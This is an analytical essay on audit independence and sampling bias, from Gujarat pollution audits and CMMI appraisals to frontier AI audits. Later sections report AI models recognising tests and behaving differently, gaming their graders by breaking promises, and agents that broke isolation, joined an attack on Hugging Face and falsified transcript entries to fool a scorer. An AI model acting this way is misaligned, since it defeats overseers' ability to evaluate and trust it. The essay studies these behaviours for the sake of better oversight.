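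The second study gives more reason to doubt that better expertise would solve the problem. The agency had people who could see the risk, but a different team produced the rating.

Most reforms have still let companies choose and pay their own auditors and rating agencies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put American company auditors under a supervisory board, but Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported this. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. Sarbanes-Oxley and the later Dodd-Frank financial reform law also restricted the other services that auditors or rating agencies could sell to the companies they examined. When Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed an outside auditor's incentives,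 so they had tested one themselves.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly pollution audits of the plants that could pollute the most since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The system already had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Prices were also too low for many auditors to have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000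 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
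- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made back-checks, which repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

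Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, and particulates are the soot and dust in the plants' smoke.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
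| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of audit readings within the limit over back-check readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The back-checks also didn't find the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit, as they would have if it had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up exactly as much as the law required. Auditors even failed to report how clean some very clean plants were, apparently because writing down a safe number was cheaper than measuring.

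The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the remaining 39% shows. The most persuasive evidence comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group than at the others. Better firms joining the reform cannot explain this difference, nor can auditors having more money overall, since a richer firm could have spent more on measurements in both groups.

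Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution was less clear. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

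The experiment does not show whether copying only the cheapest of the four parts would work, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. If auditors receive higher pay but nobody checks their readings, a plant can still bribe them. Back-checks do little if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. An auditor whom the plant cannot dismiss will still cut corners if the fee does not cover the measurements.

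There is some evidence about which parts of the reform mattered. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, while in the other group it did not. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same moment. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also became more accurate, though the researchers treat that finding as tentative.

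Two conditions in Gujarat made the reform easier than it would be for software. First, a college could measure the dust in a chimney again ten days later, whereas two honest appraisers may read the same project plan and disagree about whether it satisfies a CMMI practice. Second, truthful reports had consequences. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants at least once. A software buyer can take its business elsewhere only if it learns in time that a supplier's level 5 rating is inflated.

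### Who pays for AI audits

Groups that assess frontier AI models get most of their funding from philanthropy and AI developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some have refused developers' payments for their most sensitive work, as METR did at Anthropic and Transluce did at OpenAI, but accepted free use of models or computing power. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict but makes evaluators dependent on donors, who can lose interest. Koivula and Tlaie think philanthropy is too unpredictable to support auditing on the scale they want.

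Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI (where Brundage works) and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under the forum's first standard, AEF-1, payment should not depend on an audit's results, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer.

The rule on payment resembles the CMMI Institute's ban on guaranteed levels and has the same gap, because an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope that a favorable report will lead to another contract. Brundage and colleagues accept that the rule is not enough on its own.

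Disclosure also has limits. A reader who knows that a developer paid for an audit may trust it less, but cannot tell how much less or which findings to doubt. In Gujarat everyone knew who paid the auditors. The regulator responded by giving most of the reports only a formal review, and the reports were no more accurate as a result of the disclosure.

Individual auditors can also have a conflict of interest if they own shares in the company they audit. Many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer used to work for one, and they may hold shares that they cannot sell quickly because the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A recent employee could still contribute as a specialist with a narrow task. Anthropic prefers a stricter rule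 under which auditors hold no shares at all, but that could leave too few experts to do the work.

The small number of developers also makes it hard for auditors to pass a common test of independence. In other kinds of auditing, the test is whether one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. An audit firm that worked only for those five, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its fees from each and fail at either threshold. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors might need other customers, or that the threshold might need to be higher.

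### Access as payment

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs access that only the developer can give. METR and Apollo Research could not do the work they are known for without access to unreleased models and internal records. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes these groups and Transluce as surviving on whatever access they can negotiate. In the inequality above, G includes continued access, which a developer can offer or withdraw without paying the evaluator.

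Brundage and colleagues warn that this may quietly pressure evaluators to avoid findings that would annoy their hosts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews studies showing that developers also decide which researchers without a contract may examine their models and in what form, and that those who probe the models anyway risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

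So far, the embedded evaluators have been willing to offend the companies they evaluate. METR told Anthropic in the summer that its models might already have crossed a warning threshold, and Apollo Research complained publicly in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. These cases are encouraging, but readers of a published report can't tell whether a finding was softened. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of a back-check on an AI evaluator, so there is no measure of how often findings are softened.

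### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels they cite. That is close to what large American companies pay for their financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

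This plan resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat reform. Rotation deserves less confidence, since the old Gujarat system already had a three-year limit and still produced false readings. Random assignment would also be hard to copy. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, all doing much the same job, whereas frontier AI has a handful of experienced evaluators with different specialities. A lottery might send a group that studies deception to test for biological weapons. The fund's managers would have to choose the evaluators, so any influence developers had over them would matter a great deal. The nonprofit's independence is even more important because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting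 the money, allocating it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate tasks, and a developer that lost control of one might keep its influence through another.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it prefers an accurate audit to a flattering one. Brundage and colleagues find this attractive. But insurers can only price risks they can roughly estimate and survive, and they may be unable to do either with a catastrophe caused by AI. Koivula and Tlaie add that the idea needs strong liability laws, because a developer that won't have to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy insurance.

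Other options include a levy on the whole industry, a pool run by a regulator, and payments from businesses that use AI in high-risk work. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence, and the Gujarat experiment is one of the few tests they can cite. In January they called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the market grew much larger and its practices became harder to change.

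The Obernolte-Trahan bill in the US Congress, as the Washington Examiner piece describes it, would make verification compulsory for the most powerful models. Licensed private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Developers would then need an evaluator and could no longer respond to an unwelcome one by going without. But they could still look for a more lenient one if the law let them choose among licence holders. Licensing may not prevent this, since lead appraisers were licensed too, including the one who stayed in the room with Smith's executive.

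The government could also do the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing, since there are only about five laboratories to cover. With a single, publicly funded auditor, developers could not shop around for a lenient one. But the institute is concerned about capacity. Under the framework it analyses, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. An agency with too few staff would then finish too late to affect the release, even though it was independent of the developers.

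## What the appraiser is shown

An appraiser with no financial reason to please a company can still give it the wrong rating if the company controls what the appraiser sees. The company can offer only its best projects, or it can make whichever projects the appraiser picks look better than they are.

### A rating from a tenth of the projects

A CMM team usually examined only 10% to 30% of a company's projects, but every outsourcing company that Koch interviewed in 2004 claimed its rating for the whole company. They argued that all staff are supposed to follow one central process from level 3 upwards, so if the examined projects follow it at level 5, the others presumably do too.

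That argument takes for granted what a buyer most wants to know. Koch pointed out that a company might have changed its process since the appraisal, moved into new kinds of work, bought firms that nobody had appraised, or hired faster than it could train. The rating may also rest entirely on the work of teams other than the one a buyer gets. Margo Visitacion, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Koch that a buyer should want everyone on its own project to have gone through the assessment.

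The US Defense Department had similar trouble. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the sampling procedures had not ensured that appraisals covered enough of the rated unit. Some organisations also delayed using their appraised processes on new projects, or never used them there. The 2006 version of CMMI therefore required organisations to apply their standard processes from the start of each project.

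### Picking projects and drawing them

Take a company with 40 projects, of which only 10 follow the process it advertises. An appraiser examines four. If the company picks the four, all of them can come from the good 10, and the company will seem to be in excellent order. If the appraiser draws them at random, the chance that all four are good is

(10/40) × (9/39) × (8/38) × (7/37) ≈ 0.0023

or about 0.2%. Nobody has to lie to get the first result, and the appraiser can examine the four projects with complete honesty and skill.

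The random draw works so well here because three-quarters of the projects are bad. In a better company, where 36 projects follow the process and four do not, a random draw of four misses all the bad ones about 64% of the time, and a larger sample reduces that chance only slowly.

| Projects drawn from 40 | Chance of missing all 4 bad projects | Chance of missing a single bad project |
|---|---|---|
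| 4 | 64% | 90% |
| 8 | 39% | 80% |
| 12 | 22% | 70% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |

A software buyer can usually tolerate this, because a company that follows the process in nine projects out of ten probably deserves its rating, and an appraiser who misses the tenth has made a small mistake.

The same arithmetic is much more worrying when one failure could do enormous harm. Suppose an AI model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An auditor who checks 1,000 tasks at random has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, and would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A model that handles a million tasks a day would fail about a hundred times a day. Random samples are good for measuring ordinary practice, but to find a rare failure the auditor also has to look where it is most likely, which is the opposite of what a company does when it picks its own best projects.

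### Forty projects, then a formula, then a lottery

The early CMMI rules left a lot to judgement. *How Many Sampling Factors Does It Take…?* (Campo, 2012), a tutorial from the defence contractor Raytheon, traces how they changed. Under the 2001 method, a team would "typically" look at two or more examples of each process, and choosing a valid sample was recommended but not required. In a 2005 presentation, the Business Transformation Institute complained that the method gave little guidance on how to build a representative sample, and warned that a sample could include unusually good projects.

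The 2006 revision was stricter. A company had to identify whatever made its projects differ, such as location or type of work, and its sample had to cover all of these differences. The team had to record what percentage of the unit's people and projects the sample covered. If the unit had more than three projects, the sample also had to include three examples of each project-level practice. According to Campo, the rule's designers hoped for evidence spread over many projects, but "all too often" three projects supplied all of it. In his data, the distribution of projects per appraisal spiked at three.

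A formula had replaced the rule of three by 2012. The company first sorted its projects into groups that worked in similar ways. The minimum number of projects from each group was then

number of groups × projects in this group ÷ all projects

rounded to the nearest whole number, but never less than one. Campo's example is a fictional company with 149 projects in five groups of 4, 49, 5, 16 and 75. The formula gives 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3 projects, so the team would examine 8 of the 149, or about 5%.

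Before rounding, the formula's results for all the groups add up to the number of groups, however many projects the company has. A company with two groups could satisfy it with two or three projects, whether it had 20 projects or 2,000. A company that reported fewer differences among its projects therefore had to show fewer of them. About 70% of the appraisals in Campo's data used four projects or fewer, and in 11 cases the sample left out at least one group, contrary to the rules.

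The company also kept a say in which projects represented each group. Campo's tutorial advises it to consider whether a project is far enough along to have the right evidence, whether it has a customer review that week and whether the work is classified. These are sensible questions, but the company could also use any of them as a respectable excuse to leave out a project in trouble.

In January 2019 the steward's computer system took over drawing samples. This removed the most obvious way to cheat, though the company and its appraiser can still influence the result somewhat. Under CMMI Institute's sampling policy, the lead appraiser may reject the first draw and then the second. The third is final, unless the appraiser opens a new appraisal and waits through the notice period again. The sponsor may also ask in advance to include a particular project.

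The right to reject two draws makes little difference in a bad company but a large difference in a fairly good one. In the example with 10 good projects out of 40, three tries raise the chance of a perfect sample from 0.2% to about 0.7%. In the example with four bad projects, they raise the chance of missing all four from 64% to about 96%. These figures assume that the company knows where its problems are and that the appraiser, whom it has hired, rejects any draw the company dislikes. An appraiser who used the right only to correct real mistakes would do no damage.

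The company also supplies the list of projects from which the system draws, and the system cannot draw a project that is not on it. The company may define the organisational unit so that it excludes maintenance work, for instance. The steward's staff review these lists. CMMI Institute's *Scoping an Organizational Unit for Sampling* (2020) reports multiple cases in which the list misstated which areas of practice a project could provide evidence for. *Appraisal Project and Organizational Support Function Eligibility*, also from the institute, says that it has rejected appraisals that included projects closed or inactive for more than six months. Reviewers can spot an old project on the list more easily than they can notice that a current one is missing.

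Another weakness is that the company learns early which projects will be examined. According to CMMI Institute's *Randomly Generated Samples* (2023), the lead appraiser must accept the sample at least 30 days before the main examination, so the company has a month to tidy the chosen projects' files and rehearse their staff. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, by contrast, auditors did not know which of their readings the engineering colleges would repeat.

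### Coached staff and borrowed documents

Jesse Martak, who had run a development group in the defence business of Westinghouse, told Koch how easily contractors had crammed for the 1987 questionnaire: "We knew how to work the system." When lead appraisers arrived in 1991, Martak warned his managers that nobody could fake their way past a good one. He later became a lead appraiser, so he may have been biased in the profession's favour.

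O'Connell and Saiedian (2000), in *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, were less confident. They studied the evaluations that the Defense Department and other customers used to judge contractors, and described how contractors distorted the results by offering unsuitable sample projects, coaching their staff, giving deliberately vague answers and supplying too much detail. A vague answer gives the evaluator nothing to check, and too many documents can use up the few days the evaluator has on site.

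Evaluations of this kind served the customer, not the company being examined, so better rules about who pays the appraiser, like those in Gujarat, would not be enough to stop staging. The company would still know more about its own work than any appraiser, and it would still want the contract.

David Constant, a lead appraiser at the consultancy Process Inc., once found that managers had coached every developer he was due to interview. He stopped the interviews and began naming the people he wanted to see just before each conversation. He learned that the company was very good and would easily have reached its level without any coaching. Coached answers do not prove that a company is bad, but they make it hard for an appraiser to tell how good it is.

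Constant's remedy costs almost nothing and works best in a large organisation, where managers cannot rehearse everyone equally well. It offers less protection in a small one, and most appraised units have no more than 50 full-time employees, few enough for a manager to brief in an afternoon.

Documents pose a different problem, since surprise doesn't help an appraiser check them. CMMI Institute's *Data Sufficiency*, a notice to lead appraisers, reports several cases in which the evidence did not belong to the organisation under appraisal. The institute requires appraisers to be able to trace every document and statement to the appraised unit's own projects and support functions. An appraiser who finds that a company has supplied fraudulent evidence should alert the institute, which will reject the appraisal if it concludes that the appraiser knowingly accepted such evidence. The notice also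 warns that an appraiser who cannot read the company's language depends on an interpreter's skill and objectivity.

Evidence can also be genuine but too new. In 2006 the SEI began requiring documents to predate the start of the appraisal (Hayes, 2006, *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals*). This prevents a company from writing a missing plan while the appraisal team is on site. It does less to stop a company that starts writing months earlier or, depending on which day counts as the start, as soon as it learns which projects the appraiser will examine.

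Some evidence is hard to classify as either real or staged. The Process Group (2009), a consultancy, warned companies against building a "paper factory" of training records and emails such as "We assigned this to Fred". These emails may all be true, but if staff write them only because an appraiser will ask, they are weak evidence that Fred did the work. Records that a project generates anyway, such as the dated history of changes to its code, are more convincing because nobody made them for the appraiser and inventing them would take much more effort.

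### Models outside the audit

The choice of models affects an AI audit much as the choice of projects affects a software process appraisal. An auditor who examines only publicly available models may miss the most capable ones. In *Scoop*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Sources told her that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

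That would make the gap permanent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for its own use of its models. A model used only inside its developer can write code for the company's systems, generate training data for its successors and help with safety research, so it has many opportunities to cause trouble even with no outside customers.

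Anthropic gave an example in its August 2026 risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff relied heavily on an internal model called Model 2 for coding, agentic work and data generation, but the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes. Anthropic also admitted it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities.

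Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2, but in a report whose contents it controlled. An audit limited to released products would have left the model out without breaking any rule. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a developer's internal use of AI. METR, whose pilot in early 2026 included internal models, wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of this kind.

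An auditor can also examine the right model in the wrong configuration. A model normally runs inside other software, often called a scaffold, that gives it instructions, tools and a memory. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that one scaffold raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum and left another model's score unchanged. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the model alone how a different scaffold will affect it. The paper recommends that evaluators state which configuration they tested and which claims about real use the result supports. Otherwise, a developer could advertise a good result for one configuration as if it covered every product built on the model, much as outsourcing firms advertised the rating of one division.

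### When a model recognises the test

Even an auditor who tests the right model in the right configuration may not see how it ordinarily behaves. Models can often tell that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they can.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the first of these abilities in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A score of 0.8 means the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record about 80% of the time.

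The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). All three companies have released stronger models since, so today's models would probably score higher. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores show what the models can recognise when asked, not what they notice unprompted or act on. The real-use records also came mostly from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

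The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added it. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another such experiment, by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which the effect varied in size and direction between models.

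On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's skill at spotting tests is a poor predictor of whether it acts on what it spots, or can control whether it does. If these findings are right, a high score for recognizing tests does not show that a model behaves better under test, and a model that never mentions the test is not necessarily behaving naturally.

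The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to solve the problem with more realistic tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated sessions with records of the institute's own staff using the coding assistant Claude Code. When the simulations used ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell them from the real sessions. The best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

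The most important simulations gave a model working as a research assistant the chance to sabotage AI safety research. They were less convincing, and the models could still tell them from real use. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test unprompted in 36.3% of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it studied. But Souly and colleagues concede that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it would go unnoticed, and that their tests might not catch such a model.

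Test designers can make the files, tools and messages look real, but they cannot disguise the task itself. If real users hardly ever give a model a good opportunity to sabotage safety research, such an opportunity is itself a sign of a test. The rare and dangerous failures that random sampling is likely to miss are therefore also the hardest to test for without the model detecting the test.

Some developers discard runs in which the model appears to have recognised the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits of each model, in scenarios where the model had a chance to weaken some control over itself, for example by rigging an assessment that decided whether it stayed in use. The developer dropped any run that a second model, acting as judge, flagged for such recognition. The remaining runs can still include those in which a model recognised the test without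 giving any sign of it. If recognition makes a model behave better, these runs will still make it look too safe. The report cautions that the models' behaviour might not persist outside scenarios they may recognise as artificial.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator went further and declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Similarly, a CMMI appraisal team that cannot agree gives no level. Withholding a verdict frustrates everyone who wanted an answer, but readers learn more from it than from a favourable result that the evaluator does not believe.

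### Models that side with the grader

A model may also learn to tailor its answers to whoever scores it. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader rewards a model for good answers. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. A model that learned either lesson would behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

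In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

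The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. Across 14 coding tests, the late version also tended to side with the grader more than the early one did, though the strength of this trend varied by test.

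The results show that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it believes the scorer wants, and that ordinary training can strengthen this dependence without anyone intending it. They don't show how often a current product would break a promise, because the models tested were unfinished versions of one that OpenAI has since surpassed, and the company's released models also go through safety training.

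A model that behaves well only when it is being scored would still do well on a safety test. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a model is sound and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is of this other kind. If both kinds of model pass every test, the auditor should still be 90% sure after a thousand passes. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument formally. It adds that the model does not need to know for certain that it is being tested, because its behaviour can depend on any regular difference between tests and real use, such as the style of the prompts.

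### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents put a great deal of effort into finding out how their work would be scored. OpenAI had given them a hacking test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be to understand the automated scorer rather than to steal the answers.

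Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that after the agents found the answers, they kept working together and turned their attention to the system that would score their performance. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. Because of a flaw in the test, many of the agents had received tasks with no legitimate solution. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale.

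Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, since their target was the scorer. This makes the incident less sinister than it might sound, but auditors rely on the same sort of transcripts, and a false entry misleads a human just as well as a machine.

The incident also shows how much it matters which models an audit covers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. An audit of OpenAI's public products that summer would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the unreleased model.

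OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, which excluded earlier episodes in training and the later compromise of its own systems. The investigators had two days on site at first, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts, about 1,300 in the end. Wijk and colleagues write that this greatly strengthened their report, and OpenAI deserves credit for it. But the correction depended on the investigators noticing what was missing and on OpenAI agreeing to supply it. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

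### Remedies that carry over to AI

The most useful thing to borrow from CMMI is a sample that the company does not choose. A developer could give its auditor a list of all its substantial models, including internal ones, with their saved versions, configurations and training runs. The auditor would draw some of these at random and pick others because they looked risky. The developer should not have the right to reject two draws, as companies do under CMMI. As in CMMI, the list could be incomplete, but training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so the auditor could compare the list with the company's computing records. Brundage and colleagues already include such records among the information auditors should be able to see.

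Records of ordinary use are the AI equivalent of a project's own dated files. They show what a model did when nobody was testing it, and a developer has far more of them than a software contractor has meeting minutes. Privacy limits who may read them, and after July 2026 an auditor would also want to know that the agents could not alter them. They are less helpful for a new model, which has no history. Williams and colleagues proposed a partial solution, in which a new model rewrites the last replies in real conversations between users and an older model. But Li and colleagues found that the older model's style remained detectable even when the new model replaced the last nine messages.

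Unannounced checks would prevent a developer from preparing a special version of a model or switching on extra safeguards for the visit. They require an auditor with continuing access, such as METR now has at Anthropic, because a team that must negotiate each visit can hardly arrive unannounced.

Staff interviews also transfer well to AI audits, provided the auditor chooses whom to interview. Constant got honest answers by naming people at the last moment, which was meant to prevent coaching. OpenAI has the right to approve in advance which employees speak with its embedded assessors, so it has the time and opportunity to coach them. There is no evidence that it has done so, but an assessor would have trouble proving that it had not.

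None of these remedies deals with a model that recognises the test, and software appraisal offers no precedent for one. A project's files do not change on their own when an appraiser opens them, so somebody in the company has to arrange the deception. Managers coach the staff or borrow documents, and an auditor can thwart this by arriving unannounced. An AI audit may mislead both the developer and the auditor even when the developer is honest, the auditor independent and the sample random. An unannounced visit does not solve this, because the model can recognise a test from the task it is given.

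Researchers are trying to get around this by examining a model's internals instead of relying on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is promising, but it requires access to the model's internals, which developers do not give to every evaluator. Hua and colleagues also knew when they had found the difference in behaviour because they had created it themselves, an advantage that an auditor of a frontier model would lack.

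## How the findings become a level

Even when the appraiser is independent, the sample is random and the evidence is genuine, the team has to reduce hundreds of judgements to one number from 1 to 5. That number can be misleading because of the rule that combines the judgements and because two competent people may read the same evidence differently.

### One shortfall out of five

The 1987 questionnaire had 85 graded yes-or-no questions. A company could answer them in more than 10^25 ways, and each set of answers led to one of five levels. Any grade discards information, so its usefulness depends on which differences between companies it preserves.

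The rule is easiest to follow in ISO/IEC 15504, a standard for process assessment that grew out of an international project called SPICE. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes the draft version. For the first three levels, assessors rate five attributes of a process as not, partially, largely or fully achieved. Level 1 requires the process to achieve its purpose at least largely. Level 2 requires it to achieve its purpose fully and to have its schedule and outputs at least largely under control. Level 3 requires all three of those attributes to be fully achieved, and the process must also, at least largely, follow a standard definition and have the right people and tools.

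These four invented processes show what the rule does:

| Achieves its purpose | Schedule managed | Outputs controlled | Standard definition | People and tools | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largely | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully | 1 |
| Fully | Largely | Largely | Not | Not | 2 |
| Fully | Fully | Largely | Fully | Fully | 2 |
| Fully | Fully | Fully | Largely | Largely | 3 |

The process in the top row is one step short of perfect and gets the lowest level in the table. The one below it has no standard definition and lacks suitable staff, yet it gets a higher level. The reason is that a process that doesn't quite do its job shouldn't earn much credit for good paperwork. But a buyer who sees only the level can't tell a nearly perfect process from one that has barely started. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of marks, 4 lead to level 3, 60 to level 2, 448 to level 1 and 512 to no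 level at all.

ISO/IEC 15504 applies this rule to one process at a time. A CMMI maturity level covers a whole organisational unit, so the unit can fall short in more areas. In the software edition of CMMI version 1.1, a unit normally had to satisfy 7 areas of practice for level 2, 18 for level 3 and 22 for level 5, and one unsatisfied area kept it at a lower level.

Suppose a good company has a 95% chance of satisfying the team in each area, and that the areas are independent. Its chance of passing all 18 and reaching level 3 is 0.95^18, or about 40%. For a 99% chance, it would need a 99.94% chance in every area. Real areas are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but they show how much can depend on the last doubtful area. A team that has agreed on the other 17 may therefore be strongly tempted to be generous about that one.

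### The dispute of 1991

In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, published in July 1991, Bollinger and McGowan criticized the early grading system, which was meant to help the Defense Department rank contractors. They focused on the statistical reliability of the grades and concluded that the system was so badly flawed that the SEI should abandon it rather than modify it. They also wanted assessors to record a company's existing processes in a structured form, preferably as diagrams, which would have given readers a description as well as a grade.

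In their later article, *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) called the 85 answers "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from federal contracts. A simplified example shows why the number of answers matters. Suppose a level depends on 20 questions and a company needs 16 yeses, the 80% that the 1987 method required. A company that deserves exactly 16 should pass, but if the evaluators misjudge each answer 5% of the time, it will fail about 49% of evaluations. Errors at this rate rarely change the result for companies far from the threshold, but they often do for those near it.

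Humphrey and Curtis (1991) defended the SEI in a reply in the same issue, *Comments on 'a critical look'*. They objected that the SEI told evaluators not to base their contract recommendations on maturity grades, and that the critics had misunderstood the statistics behind the levels, among other things. According to Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997), in *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire and the SPICE Capability Dimension*, the reply quoted a reliability of 0.9 for the questions at levels 2 and 3 but gave no details of the studies behind it.

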